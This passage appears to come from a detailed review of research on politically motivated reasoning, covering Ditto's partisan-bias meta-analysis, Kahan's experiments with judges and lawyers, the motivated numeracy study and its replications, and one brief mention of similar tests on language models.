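Most of the researchers wanted to show that partisan bias exists, not to compare the two sides, so only 11 of the 48 articles reported enough data to calculate separate figures for liberals and conservatives. Ditto's team asked the other researchers for their data but could not get it for ten articles. The final analysis covered 51 experiments and more than 18,000 people.

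The average correlation between information being politically congruent and people judging it favourably was 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If equal numbers of people saw each version, this is a difference of about half a standard deviation. That is a substantial bias, but the two sets of ratings still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen rating of congruent information would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of incongruent information about 64% of the time.

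In the meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar across methods and political topics. This is the strongest evidence for Kahan's prediction that every group is about equally biased, though different prior beliefs could also produce this result.

### Whether the two sides are equally biased

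In *False Equivalence*, the psychologists Baron and Jost (2019) rejected the conclusion that left and right are similarly biased. They argued that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between the two sides. For example, an experimenter who wants to demonstrate bias will naturally choose an issue on which both sides have strong opinions, such as the death penalty. If conservatives are more biased on most other issues, an average over such experiments will not show it.

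Ditto's team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including gun control, abortion, immigration, taxes, health care and global warming. They doubted that anyone could define the full set of political issues, let alone draw a representative sample from it. They also argued that a fair comparison needs issues that both sides care about. Even if both sides care equally about an issue, they may not be equally biased, because Democrats might judge a policy by its contents while Republicans judge it by which party supports it.

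The reply is persuasive about how to design a fair test, but an average can still hide large differences on particular issues. Liberals had the stronger double standard in the abortion experiment by Reimer and colleagues, and only Republicans had one in the experiments by Radnitz and Hsiao. Ditto and colleagues had suggested that each side would be more biased on issues that touch its core commitments, and that these differences would cancel out across many issues. On that view, finding that one side is more biased on a single issue is weak evidence that it is more biased in general.

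Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments did not measure bias, because it is rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes, so a person may reasonably doubt a study with a surprising result. Ditto's team replied, citing Kahan's rule, that prior beliefs should not affect the likelihood ratio, and that people who judge evidence only by whether it fits their beliefs will never learn from it that they are wrong. For this reason, the team had excluded experiments that measured only general attitudes after people read the information.

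This answer works well for experiments in which people rated the methods of a study. It works less well for others in the meta-analysis, in which people said whether they approved of a politician's behaviour or supported a policy. A Democrat who likes a welfare plan better after reading that most Democrats in Congress support it may be relying on people she trusts rather than misjudging evidence.

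The third part of the dispute was about bias among psychologists themselves. Baron and Jost thought the field tended to treat left and right as equivalent when they are not. Ditto's team was more worried about liberal bias, since most psychologists are liberals, but accepted that other biases were possible. They said they had started with no preferred answer and that their own laboratory had published results on both sides of the question.

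In *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, the political scientists Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston (2022) tested the theory that conservatives are more biased than liberals in judging political evidence because they have a greater need for certainty. They argued that earlier studies were poorly suited to testing this, and ran a national survey experiment designed to avoid those studies' weaknesses. Conservatives did report a greater need for certainty, but Guay and Johnston found little evidence that they were more biased than liberals, and no evidence that people with a greater need for certainty were more biased.

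## Judges, lawyers and law students

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public with no training in setting loyalties aside when applying a rule. Judges have that training, but in polls about three-quarters of Americans say that judges let their political views influence their decisions. Kahan and colleagues thought the polls were poor evidence that judges are biased, because people who see facts in a way that suits their group will also see bias in a fair ruling against it. In 2016 they reported an experiment in which 253 sitting judges decided two cases.

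Political scientists had already found that judges' rulings tend to match their politics, as measured, for example, by the party of the president who appointed them. Kahan and colleagues question this finding partly because litigants usually settle or drop a case when they can foresee the result, so courts mostly hear the cases that divide judges. If judges of every outlook would agree on 9,999 disputes in 10,000, and only the remaining one went to court, a study of court records would make judges look far more political than they are.

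Researchers also tend to label a ruling liberal or conservative according to who won, which ignores the judge's reasons. American antitrust law forbids "restraint of trade". Justice William Douglas thought the aim was to keep economic power dispersed, while the judge Robert Bork thought it was to protect consumers. Each view suited its holder's politics, but both are ordinary legal arguments. A judge who ruled against a company because of its owner's religion would not be making a legal argument, but researchers who look only at who won can't distinguish that ruling from one based on Douglas's or Bork's view.

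### Two cases with interchangeable parties

Besides the judges, the study had 800 members of the public, 284 law students and 217 lawyers. (Another passage of the article gives 250 students and 225 lawyers, but those figures don't add up to its total of 1,554 participants.) All the judges sat in state courts, about half in trial courts and half in appeal courts. The students came from Harvard, Yale, Temple and William & Mary, and had finished at least one semester.

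Participants imagined that they were judges and ruled on two cases, each of which depended on ambiguous words in a statute:

- **Littering.** A law forbade "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a wildlife refuge. The defendants had left 400 reusable water dispensers in the desert near the Mexican border. The government called these debris, while the defendants said they had put them there temporarily, to be used and reused. Half the participants read that the defendants were an immigrants' aid group, which had left the water for migrants at risk of dying of thirst. The other half read that they were construction workers, who would drink it themselves while building a border fence.
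- **Disclosure.** A police officer told his sister, who ran a family-planning centre, that a job applicant belonged to a campaign group on the other side of the abortion debate. He had learned this from a confidential police file. The law punished officials who "knowingly" broke a ban on such disclosures. The officer knew that the information was confidential and that police policy forbade releasing it, but said he had never heard of the law. Participants had to decide whether that was a defence. In one version the centre gave information about abortion, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives.

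Who the parties are does not affect what "debris" or "knowingly" means, but it changes which ruling fits a person's outlook. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to rule against the aid group and in favour of the fence builders, and egalitarian communitarians to do the reverse. They expected the disclosure case to divide hierarchical communitarians from egalitarian individualists, as the protest film had. They measured outlook with four statements instead of the usual twelve because they feared judges would not finish a longer list of questions about their values.

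### How each group ruled

These are the percentages who decided that the defendants in the littering case had broken the law:

| Group | Outlook | Immigrants' aid group | Fence builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% |
| Public | Egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% |
| Students | Hierarchical individualist | 63% | 36% |
| Students | Egalitarian communitarian | 43% | 32% |
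| Lawyers | Hierarchical individualist | 40% | 33% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian communitarian | 33% | 25% |

And these are the percentages who decided that the police officer had broken the law:

| Group | Outlook | Pro-choice centre | Pro-life centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Egalitarian individualist | 52% | 60% |
| Public | Hierarchical communitarian | 53% | 39% |
| Students | Egalitarian individualist | 65% | 86% |
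| Students | Hierarchical communitarian | 78% | 63% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian individualist | 88% | 95% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical communitarian | 83% | 82% |

The public responded as predicted, especially in the littering case. Law students did so in the disclosure case, where those of each outlook judged the officer more harshly when he had helped the side they opposed. In the littering case, only the hierarchical individualist students responded as predicted. Egalitarian communitarian students were somewhat harsher on the aid group than on the fence builders.

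The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* reports that judges mostly agreed with one another, whatever their outlook and whichever version of each case they read. They generally found no violation in the littering case and a violation in the disclosure case. The regression results imply that about four in five took the majority view in each case.

Kahan and colleagues compared the groups by estimating how much more likely a person was to find a violation when that result fit the person's cultural worldview. In the public, hierarchical individualists were 36 percentage points more likely to rule against the aid group than against the fence builders, and egalitarian communitarians were 22 points more likely to do the opposite, an average of 29 points. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error.

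| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The gap between judges and the public is far too large to be due to chance. The students' level of bias is less certain, because their average bias does not differ reliably from either zero or the public's average. They were most likely about half as biased as the public.

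Kahan and colleagues also used likelihood ratios to compare possible levels of bias among the judges. The results were 20 times as probable if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points, and nearly three times as probable as if they had a bias of 5 points. The 20-to-1 ratio is partly due to chance, because the estimated bias fell below zero, which no theory predicts and which counts heavily against any positive bias. An estimate of exactly zero with the same margin of error would have favoured no bias over a 10-point bias by only about 4 to 1. The study therefore rules out a bias as large as the public's, but not one of a few points.

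### Agreement on the law, division over the climate

After deciding the cases, participants rated how much risk eight things posed to health, safety or prosperity. Four were environmental, including global warming and nuclear power. The others were legal marijuana, drug trafficking, teenage pregnancy and domestic terrorism. Judges who had agreed on the littering case were divided by outlook on these risks, in the same directions as the public.

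Kahan and colleagues describe the judges as being as divided as the public, which is roughly right. In their regression results, the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians over environmental risk was about four-fifths as wide among judges as among the public, and about half as wide among lawyers. On drugs, terrorism and teenage pregnancy, the relevant groups were slightly further apart among judges than among the public.

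The researchers conclude that judges resist identity-protective cognition when they reason about law but not about other subjects. The evidence about other subjects is weaker because the risk questions only recorded opinions and, like the 2004 survey, cannot show why people with different outlooks disagree.

### Situation sense

The judges' agreement is surprising under Kahan's theory, which predicts that people who reason well will be more divided. In an earlier study, 250 state judges solved an average of 1.23 of the three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, while the general public averages about 0.65. If reasoning skill were all that mattered, judges should have been more biased than the public.

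The researchers explain the result using Howard Margolis's work on expert judgement. Margolis thought that experts rely on recognising patterns as well as on deliberate reasoning. Strong chess players, for instance, do better mainly because thousands of hours of play have taught them which positions are promising, not because they calculate more moves ahead. A doctor has to recognise which diseases the symptoms might indicate before knowing which tests to order. Experts then improve this ability through deliberate reasoning, by reviewing their successes and mistakes.

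The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had made a similar argument about law in the mid-20th century. He argued that lawyers so often agree on the result of a case that the written rules don't settle because training and practice give them "situation sense", the ability to see what type of dispute a case is and how such disputes should end. On this account, a judge reading the littering case notices that the owners meant to use the dispensers again, and pays little attention to who they are. The skill is specific to law, so it doesn't help the judge with questions about climate change.

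Lawyers ruled much as the judges did, which suggests that daily practice is not the only reason judges are impartial. The law students fell between the lawyers and the public, which fits a skill that people acquire gradually. However, the researchers compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through law school. People who become lawyers may already differ from the public, and a larger share of them may have known the relevant law.

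Kahan and colleagues also think that climate scientists probably resist identity protection within their own field, as judges do, although they accept that a study of scientists would be much better evidence. They think fair rulings will not convince the public that courts are fair. In their experiment, 65% of the public thought that the immigrants' aid group had broken the law, while most judges thought it had not. Many people would see a ruling for the group as political even if every judge had ignored who the defendants were.

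### What the two cases leave out

The protest experiment raised the worry that jurors would see facts differently, a danger the researchers called cognitive illiberalism. The 2016 study did not test whether judges would too, because nobody disputed what the defendants had done in either case and participants only had to say what the statute meant. Trial judges often also have to decide what happened, from conflicting testimony or unclear film. Experience of reading statutes may not help them decide whether a crowd was blocking a door. Showing judges the protest film would have been a closer test.

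The cases may also have been easier for professionals than for the public. The wording was ambiguous, and the Supreme Court had read similar uses of "knowingly" in opposite ways in 1971 and 1985. Even so, between 82% and 95% of lawyers in each group ruled against the officer, so outlook could make little difference. Judges might be less consistent in cases that divide the profession. Kahan and colleagues say such cases are the most likely to reach court, so the study may be a poor guide to the few disputes that make the news, though a good one to the many that lawyers settle early.

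The judges were volunteers, too. About 200 answered invitations sent to people attending judicial conferences, and the rest came from online lectures. The invitation described the study as being about legal reasoning among judges, lawyers, students and the public. Judges who value impartiality may have been more willing to take part, and participants had a reason to answer carefully. But they could not easily have guessed the study's purpose, because each judge read only one version of each case. No federal judges took part, so the results are weak evidence about the Supreme Court, which faces the strongest accusations of political bias.

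### Other experiments on judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2016 experiment with the same two cases. The closest later test is a much larger set of 25 experiments with more than 2,200 judges, reported by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2017) in *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*. The hypothetical cases covered bankruptcy, crime and civil disputes. Judges' politics had either no effect on their rulings or an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly half the average partisan bias that Ditto and colleagues found in the public.

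This result is compatible with the 2016 study. Where judges split about 80 to 20, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would change their rulings by about 7 percentage points, which a study with a margin of error of 12 points could easily miss. Such an effect would not necessarily be identity protection, since liberal and conservative judges can disagree about the purpose of bankruptcy law.

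In an older experiment, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci tried to separate legal values from bias by giving judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. Political views affected how much weight both groups gave the research in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional, a question that involves moral judgement. On the narrower question of whether a court should admit the research as evidence, political views affected only the students. Kahan and colleagues take this as support for their own finding.

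Judges can agree with one another and still be biased. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie asked judges to rule on a defence under a medical-marijuana law. More judges accepted the medical evidence of a married accountant with three children than that of an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike. Kahan and colleagues object that the law required a serious condition, and that the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer while the 19-year-old had occasional mild seizures.

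That objection does not apply to all the evidence. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, describes studies in which researchers gave judges complete files for an invented case. Clearly irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant strongly influenced the judges' decisions. Other experiments found that judges have trouble ignoring evidence they are legally required to disregard, and that learning how events turned out makes them think the outcome was easier to foresee. These results are a problem for the idea of situation sense, because they show judges attending to the wrong things while doing their own job. But if judges make these mistakes whatever their outlook, the mistakes are not examples of identity protection.

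Some patterns in court records may reflect group loyalty. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a study of racial harassment cases in which plaintiffs won 42% of the time before Black judges and 21% before white judges. Both groups of judges ruled more often for plaintiffs of their own race. Rachlinski and Wistrich find that a judge's race, sex, religion or age tends to matter when the case concerns that characteristic. The judges in the harassment cases may be siding with their own group, or they may know from experience how harassment happens. Litigants may also present their cases differently to different judges, and the selection of cases that reach court also distorts the figures.

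Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges are excellent decision makers but depart from impartiality in systematic ways. They add that researchers have mostly looked for failures, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases had their outcome changed by politics or prejudice.

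## Numerical skill and political division

Situation sense may protect judges in legal cases, but Kahan's theory predicts that general reasoning skill divides people further. Besides Kahan's 2013 study with the three puzzles, the evidence for that prediction comes from a survey about climate change and an experiment in which people read a small table of numbers. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment in several countries, and most have confirmed only half of the original result.

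### Scientific knowledge and climate risk

In January 2010, 1,540 American adults rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 for no risk to 10 for extreme risk. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared these ratings with scores on two tests. One had eight questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The other measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with problems that ranged from easy to very hard. Most people (84%) knew how many out of 100 would catch a disease with a 10% risk, but only 3% could work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram had a tumour.

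If people play down climate change because they know little science, those who know more should worry more. In fact they worried very slightly less. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. Cultural outlook mattered far more, since egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. (These groups are not simply the left and the right. The average member of each was an independent who leaned slightly towards one party.)

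The researchers then combined the two tests into one score and looked at each group separately. People with higher scores worried a little more if they were egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less if they were hierarchical individualists (a correlation of −0.12). The groups were therefore furthest apart among the people with the highest scores.

The gap between people with strongly opposed outlooks was only slightly wider among those who scored higher in science and arithmetic. The regression results imply a gap of about 4.7 points at one standard deviation below the average score and about 5.6 points at one standard deviation above it, so most of the disagreement was already present among people with low scores.

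The gap also widened on nuclear power, from about 1.5 points to 2.6, but people with high scores saw less danger whatever their outlook. Perceived danger fell more steeply among hierarchical individualists. Kahan's theory does not explain why skilled egalitarian communitarians moved away from the position their own group tends to hold.

The survey cannot show why the gaps widened. Kahan and colleagues suggested that skilled people are better at explaining away unwelcome evidence, but the survey gave respondents no evidence to evaluate. Other differences could produce the same pattern. People who do well on such tests have usually spent longer in education and probably read more news, so they are more likely to know what politicians and commentators on their side say about the climate. Someone who has read fifty articles from sources she trusts will probably hold a firmer opinion than someone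 who has read two, even if both read fairly. The main regressions include only outlook and test scores, so they do not separate skill from education or interest in politics. The researchers called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

### The same numbers about a skin cream and a gun ban

Kahan and colleagues ran such an experiment in spring 2013 with 1,111 American adults, and published it in 2017. About half of the participants read about a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, the instructions explained, so researchers had given the cream to one group of patients and not to another, and had counted how many in each group were better or worse two weeks later. In one version, these were the results. (Participants did not see the last column.)

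| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not. The correct answer was that users were more likely to get worse, because a smaller share of them recovered. But the researchers chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts make the cream seem to work. Someone who looks only at the top row sees that three times as many users got better as got worse. Someone who looks only at the first column sees that 223 users got better, compared with 107 non-users, but the group that used the cream was more than twice as large. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream looked harmful at a glance but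 was helpful.

The rest of the participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. The numbers were the same but now counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. If crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without one and rose in 21, then crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. This correct answer fits the politics of a conservative Republican, while the answer the shortcuts give fits those of a liberal Democrat. Swapping the headings reverses this.

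In this experiment, the researchers sorted people by a combination of party and ideology. They say their two cultural scales gave the same kind of result, but stronger.

Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than they would have done by guessing at random. They solved an average of 3.7 problems on a nine-problem numeracy test. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped as expected. Among people who solved at least four problems, 48% read the table correctly, and among the top tenth, who solved at least seven, 75% did. Their politics made no difference. In the gun-ban versions, only 57% of the top tenth read the table correctly, and politics made a large difference.

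The next table compares people who solved seven problems with people who solved three. It shows how many percentage points more likely the numerate people were to read the gun-ban data correctly, with the 95% margin of error.

| Participants | Correct answer was congruent | Correct answer was incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

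More numerate people were much more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their side, but only slightly more likely when it did not. As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. Among people who solved seven numeracy problems, those on the side the correct answer favoured were 45 percentage points (±14) more likely to choose it than those on the other side. Among people who solved three, the difference was 25 points (±10).

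Kahan and colleagues explain this as selective effort. A numerate person accepts a shortcut's answer if it is the one she wants, but otherwise she compares the proportions and finds the mistake. A less numerate person who looks again will often miss it. This is called motivated numeracy, although *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the process involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

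The results are evidence against a simpler explanation, that partisans gave their side's answer without looking at the table. If they had, less numerate partisans would have done as well as more numerate ones whenever their side's answer was correct.

The estimate of how much numeracy widens the division is imprecise. The difference between 45 and 25 points is 20, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from 4 to 36. Only about a tenth of the sample solved seven or more problems, which would leave roughly 55 such people in the gun-ban versions, or about 14 for each combination of version and political side. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a statistical model fitted to everyone's scores.

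The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that people of all political views were about 26 points more likely to read the gun-ban table correctly when it showed crime rising under a ban. They suggest that many participants of every outlook expected a ban to fail, and so had a reason to check the numbers more carefully when they seemed to show it working. Prior belief therefore probably affected the answers even where group loyalty did not.

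### Which half of the result other researchers found

People who discuss this experiment often confuse two findings. The first, which can be called the congruence effect, is that people read the table more accurately when the correct answer suits their side. The second, the skill effect, is that this advantage is larger among numerate people. Motivated numeracy is a claim about the skill effect, so an experiment can confirm the congruence effect and still be evidence against motivated numeracy.

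Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, although the most numerate people in their experiment were no more divided than the rest. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the same experiment as a failed replication. Both teams describe the same result but use the term "motivated numeracy effect" differently. This probably also helps explain why Connor and colleagues counted four successful replications, while Stagnaro and colleagues later counted only one by an independent team, along with six papers that reported failures and three with mixed results.

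In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure to replicate the motivated numeracy effect. They gave nine data problems to 76 undergraduates at Brown University, but could fully analyse only 55 of the students. Nearly all the students were liberal and only 1% called themselves conservative, so data that matched a student's politics were in practice data that suited liberals. Students gave more correct answers when the data suited liberals, by 25 points in the more numerate half and 26 points in the less numerate half. Ballarini and Sloman said that their sample might be too small to detect the effect. Kahan and Peters, in a reply whose title called rumours of the nonreplication "greatly exaggerated", objected that the experiment was too small and differed from theirs in other ways. They also reported a successful direct replication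 with their original materials and 1,596 people.

The later experiments are less open to objections about their size, and most of them also tested new issues. Nurse and Grant found the skill effect in Australia, using the issue of climate change. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave American online workers problems on four political issues. In Sweden, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues presented the numbers as data on whether taking in refugees affects crime. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, used problems about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked British participants whether looser rules on Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support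 for extremism.

| Study | Sample | Country | Issue | Congruence effect | Skill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 students | US | Guns, police training, affirmative action | Yes | No |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | US | Guns | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Australia | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 | US | Guns, health care, welfare, climate change | Yes | No |
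| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Mostly UK | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 | Sweden | Refugees and crime | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | US | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 | UK | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

The results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) are harder to classify. Three of these researchers also worked on the COVID-19 experiment, where they say the replication failed to find the skill effect. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed, and Gustafsson and colleagues cite it among the experiments that found the congruence effect.

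Several of the studies that did not find the skill effect were poor tests of it. Connor and colleagues planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746. Their participants also solved an average of 5.4 of the seven problems on the numeracy test, so it did little to separate the good from the very good. Gustafsson and colleagues based their main analyses on the third of their participants with the strongest views. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the correct answer, so one of the two traps in the original problem was missing. In the COVID-19 experiment, numerate people did no better than others on the political tables even when the data suited their side. Since the experiment did not detect this ordinary benefit of numeracy, it was unlikely to detect its selective use.

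The successes are no stronger as a group. One comes from two of the original researchers and the other has only 504 participants.

The congruence effect is much more consistent, appearing in every row except COVID-19. That exception fits poorly with Kahan's theory. Signs of group membership were multiplying quickly in the United States in October 2020, when Maguire and colleagues ran their experiment, and a face mask was as visible a sign as any. Yet Democrats and Republicans read the tables almost identically on all four political topics. People's existing beliefs seemed to matter more than their party. In a version about symptoms, 86% of participants concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, although half of the participants saw data showing the opposite.

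Researchers have also run motivated reasoning experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 which found that giving a model a persona, such as a political affiliation, biased its answers in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues tested ten models without personas on four other experiments and did not reproduce the human pattern.

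### A test with a representative sample

Kahan and Peters also objected that researchers need a large sample of typical Americans to detect the skill effect, and that the failed replications had often used whoever was easy to recruit. This is a reasonable worry. Baker and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, and their sample was 51% liberal and 29% conservative, compared with 26% liberal and 38% conservative in the original experiment. A sample with few numerate conservatives gives little information about how they reason. People who take surveys for money may also have seen the standard numeracy puzzles before, in which case their scores partly measure practice.

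Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet this objection. Their 2,355 participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random selection from a national list of households, so people cannot sign themselves up. They consulted one of the original researchers, who confirmed that the panel was representative enough. The sample was twice as large as the original, and the team published its predictions and methods beforehand. If the skill effect had failed to appear elsewhere because the participants were unusual, it should have appeared in this experiment.

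In January 2022, each participant answered questions about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Pretests had shown that all five divided Democrats from Republicans. Participants first gave their own position and took a nine-problem numeracy test. They then read about a study that compared cities with and without a relevant policy, and saw its results in a table with the same numbers as the 2013 experiment. The researchers randomly varied which conclusion the numbers supported.

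People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer matched their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer matched their politics and by 11.0 points when it conflicted with them. The estimated difference in the effect of numeracy was 0.2 percentage points, with a P value of 0.94, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance 94% of the time if numeracy helped equally in both cases. The result was the same for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

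A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have detected the effect, and this one probably could. Kahan and Peters's original team found that the gap between the sides was 20 points wider among people who solved seven problems than among those who solved three. Those scores are about 1.9 standard deviations apart, so the gap grew by roughly 10 points per standard deviation. If Stagnaro and colleagues also measured numeracy in standard deviations, as the size of their other estimates suggests, their experiment rules out an increase of more than about 4 points per standard deviation, though a small skill effect remains possible.

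Gun control, the original issue, gave Kahan's prediction the least support. A congruent answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy. Among those above the median, it raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The more numerate people therefore seemed less biased, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). With about 470 people per issue, results for single issues are imprecise. Taxation was the only issue that leaned clearly in the predicted direction, and that result was not significant either.

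In the new experiment, unlike the original, participants stated their position on the issue before they saw the table, which may have reminded them which side they were on. But such a reminder should strengthen identity protection, so it is unlikely to explain why the skill effect vanished. American politics had also changed between 2013 and 2022, and numerate people may have behaved differently in the earlier year. The simplest explanation is that the first estimate was too high, as noisy estimates that only just reach statistical significance usually are. That does not account for the successful repeat by Kahan and Peters, and nobody seems to have explained why their results differ from those of most other teams.

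The congruence effect remained in this test, and prior beliefs explained little of it. People were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when it matched their existing beliefs about the policy, but allowing for this reduced the congruence effect only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Numeracy did not change the influence of prior beliefs either. Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that some form of motivated processing exists, but that numerical skill does not make it worse.

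Across the five issues, the gap between congruent and incongruent answers was about the same at every level of numeracy, which contradicts a prediction of both Kahan's theory and the theory that blames ignorance or careless thinking. This suggests that teaching people to handle numbers would make both sides more accurate without bringing them closer together.

The experiment does not contradict the 2012 survey. People with more scientific knowledge may still be further apart on climate change, but the reason is less likely to be that they misread evidence more selectively. They may instead have taken in more of what their own side says. Skilled people may also use their ability selectively in ways that a table cannot reveal, because a table has one correct answer and nobody can dispute the method behind it or look for a better study. Kahan's 2013 study with the puzzles, which partly supported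 the prediction, used evidence without numbers.

### Making the numbers easier to read

If people favour their own side when they read a table, a clearer table might reduce that bias. Kunda's view that people give up the conclusions they want when the evidence is plainly against them implies that it should. Researchers have tried three ways to make the correct answer clearer, with different results.

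Baker and colleagues changed the numbers to make some problems easy. In their easy skin-cream problem, 20 of 30 patients who used the cream got better, compared with 15 of 30 who did not, and the table included the totals. In nearly all the easy problems, any shortcut people used led to the correct answer. People did better on these problems, but they were still more accurate when the answer suited their politics, by about as much as on the hard problems. This is hard to reconcile with Kahan's account of selective effort, in which people go wrong because they stop at a tempting mistake, since the easy problems contained almost none.

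Ballarini and Sloman instead showed some students the competing ways to interpret the data and asked them to choose the best one before they answered. Among the more numerate students, the advantage of congruent problems fell from 25 points to 3. It also fell among the less numerate, from 26 points to 11, but they gave fewer correct answers overall, so they may have become more confused rather than less biased. The sample was small, so these figures are only suggestive.

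Gustafsson and colleagues asked people to solve the same problem twice, with help the second time. They measured participants' politics with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers conservatism, traditional values and support for strict authority. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of how to calculate the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. The researchers suspect that many participants skipped the explanation.

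In the second experiment they put the percentages in the table itself, next to the original numbers. These are the shares of people who read the prayer-room table correctly:

| Participants | Correct answer | Numbers only | With percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in authoritarianism | Congruent | 64% | 64% |
| High in authoritarianism | Incongruent | 31% | 62% |
| Low in authoritarianism | Congruent | 66% | 87% |
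| Low in authoritarianism | Incongruent | 47% | 74% |

Among people high in authoritarianism, the gap fell from 33 points to 2. Among those low in authoritarianism, it fell from 19 points to 13, but neither of those two gaps was statistically significant, with only 171 people in the four groups combined.

No group in the experiment saw the plain numbers twice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But practice alone would not easily explain why authoritarian participants improved so much when the correct answer was unwelcome and not at all when it was welcome. They could evidently accept that looser rules had reduced extremism in the study once they could see it without doing the division. About a third of them gave the wrong answer even when shown the percentages, whichever side the correct answer favoured.

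## Motive, prior belief or insincere answers

In most of the experiments described so far, people on opposite sides judged the same material differently. Kahan attributes this to a motive, the wish to stay in line with one's group. The same gap could also arise if people doubt evidence because it contradicts what they already believe, or if they see what the evidence shows but tell the researcher something else.

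Most study designs change motive, prior belief and the temptation to answer insincerely all at once. For example, a liberal Democrat who believes that gun bans reduce crime might see the table in which crime rose under a ban. The result is bad for her side, it surprises her, and reporting it correctly feels like giving the other party a point. Swapping the column headings reverses all three, so the difference between the two versions does not show which one caused it. The protest film has the same problem, because changing what the protest was about and where it took place also changed what viewers expected of the crowd.

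| Cause | What the person does | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Weighs the evidence to suit a conclusion | Making the conclusion less unwelcome |
| Prior belief | Doubts evidence that seems unlikely to be right | Comparing people who started with the same belief |
| Insincere answer | Sees what the evidence shows and says otherwise | Making a false answer costly |

### How two accurate people can disagree about a study

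In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that prior belief could explain the findings. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand extended the argument in 2020 to experiments on political reasoning in general. Like Baron and Jost, they argue that someone who cares only about the truth has reason to doubt surprising evidence. If a thermometer reads 30°C on a snowy day, for example, a sensible person suspects the thermometer is faulty.

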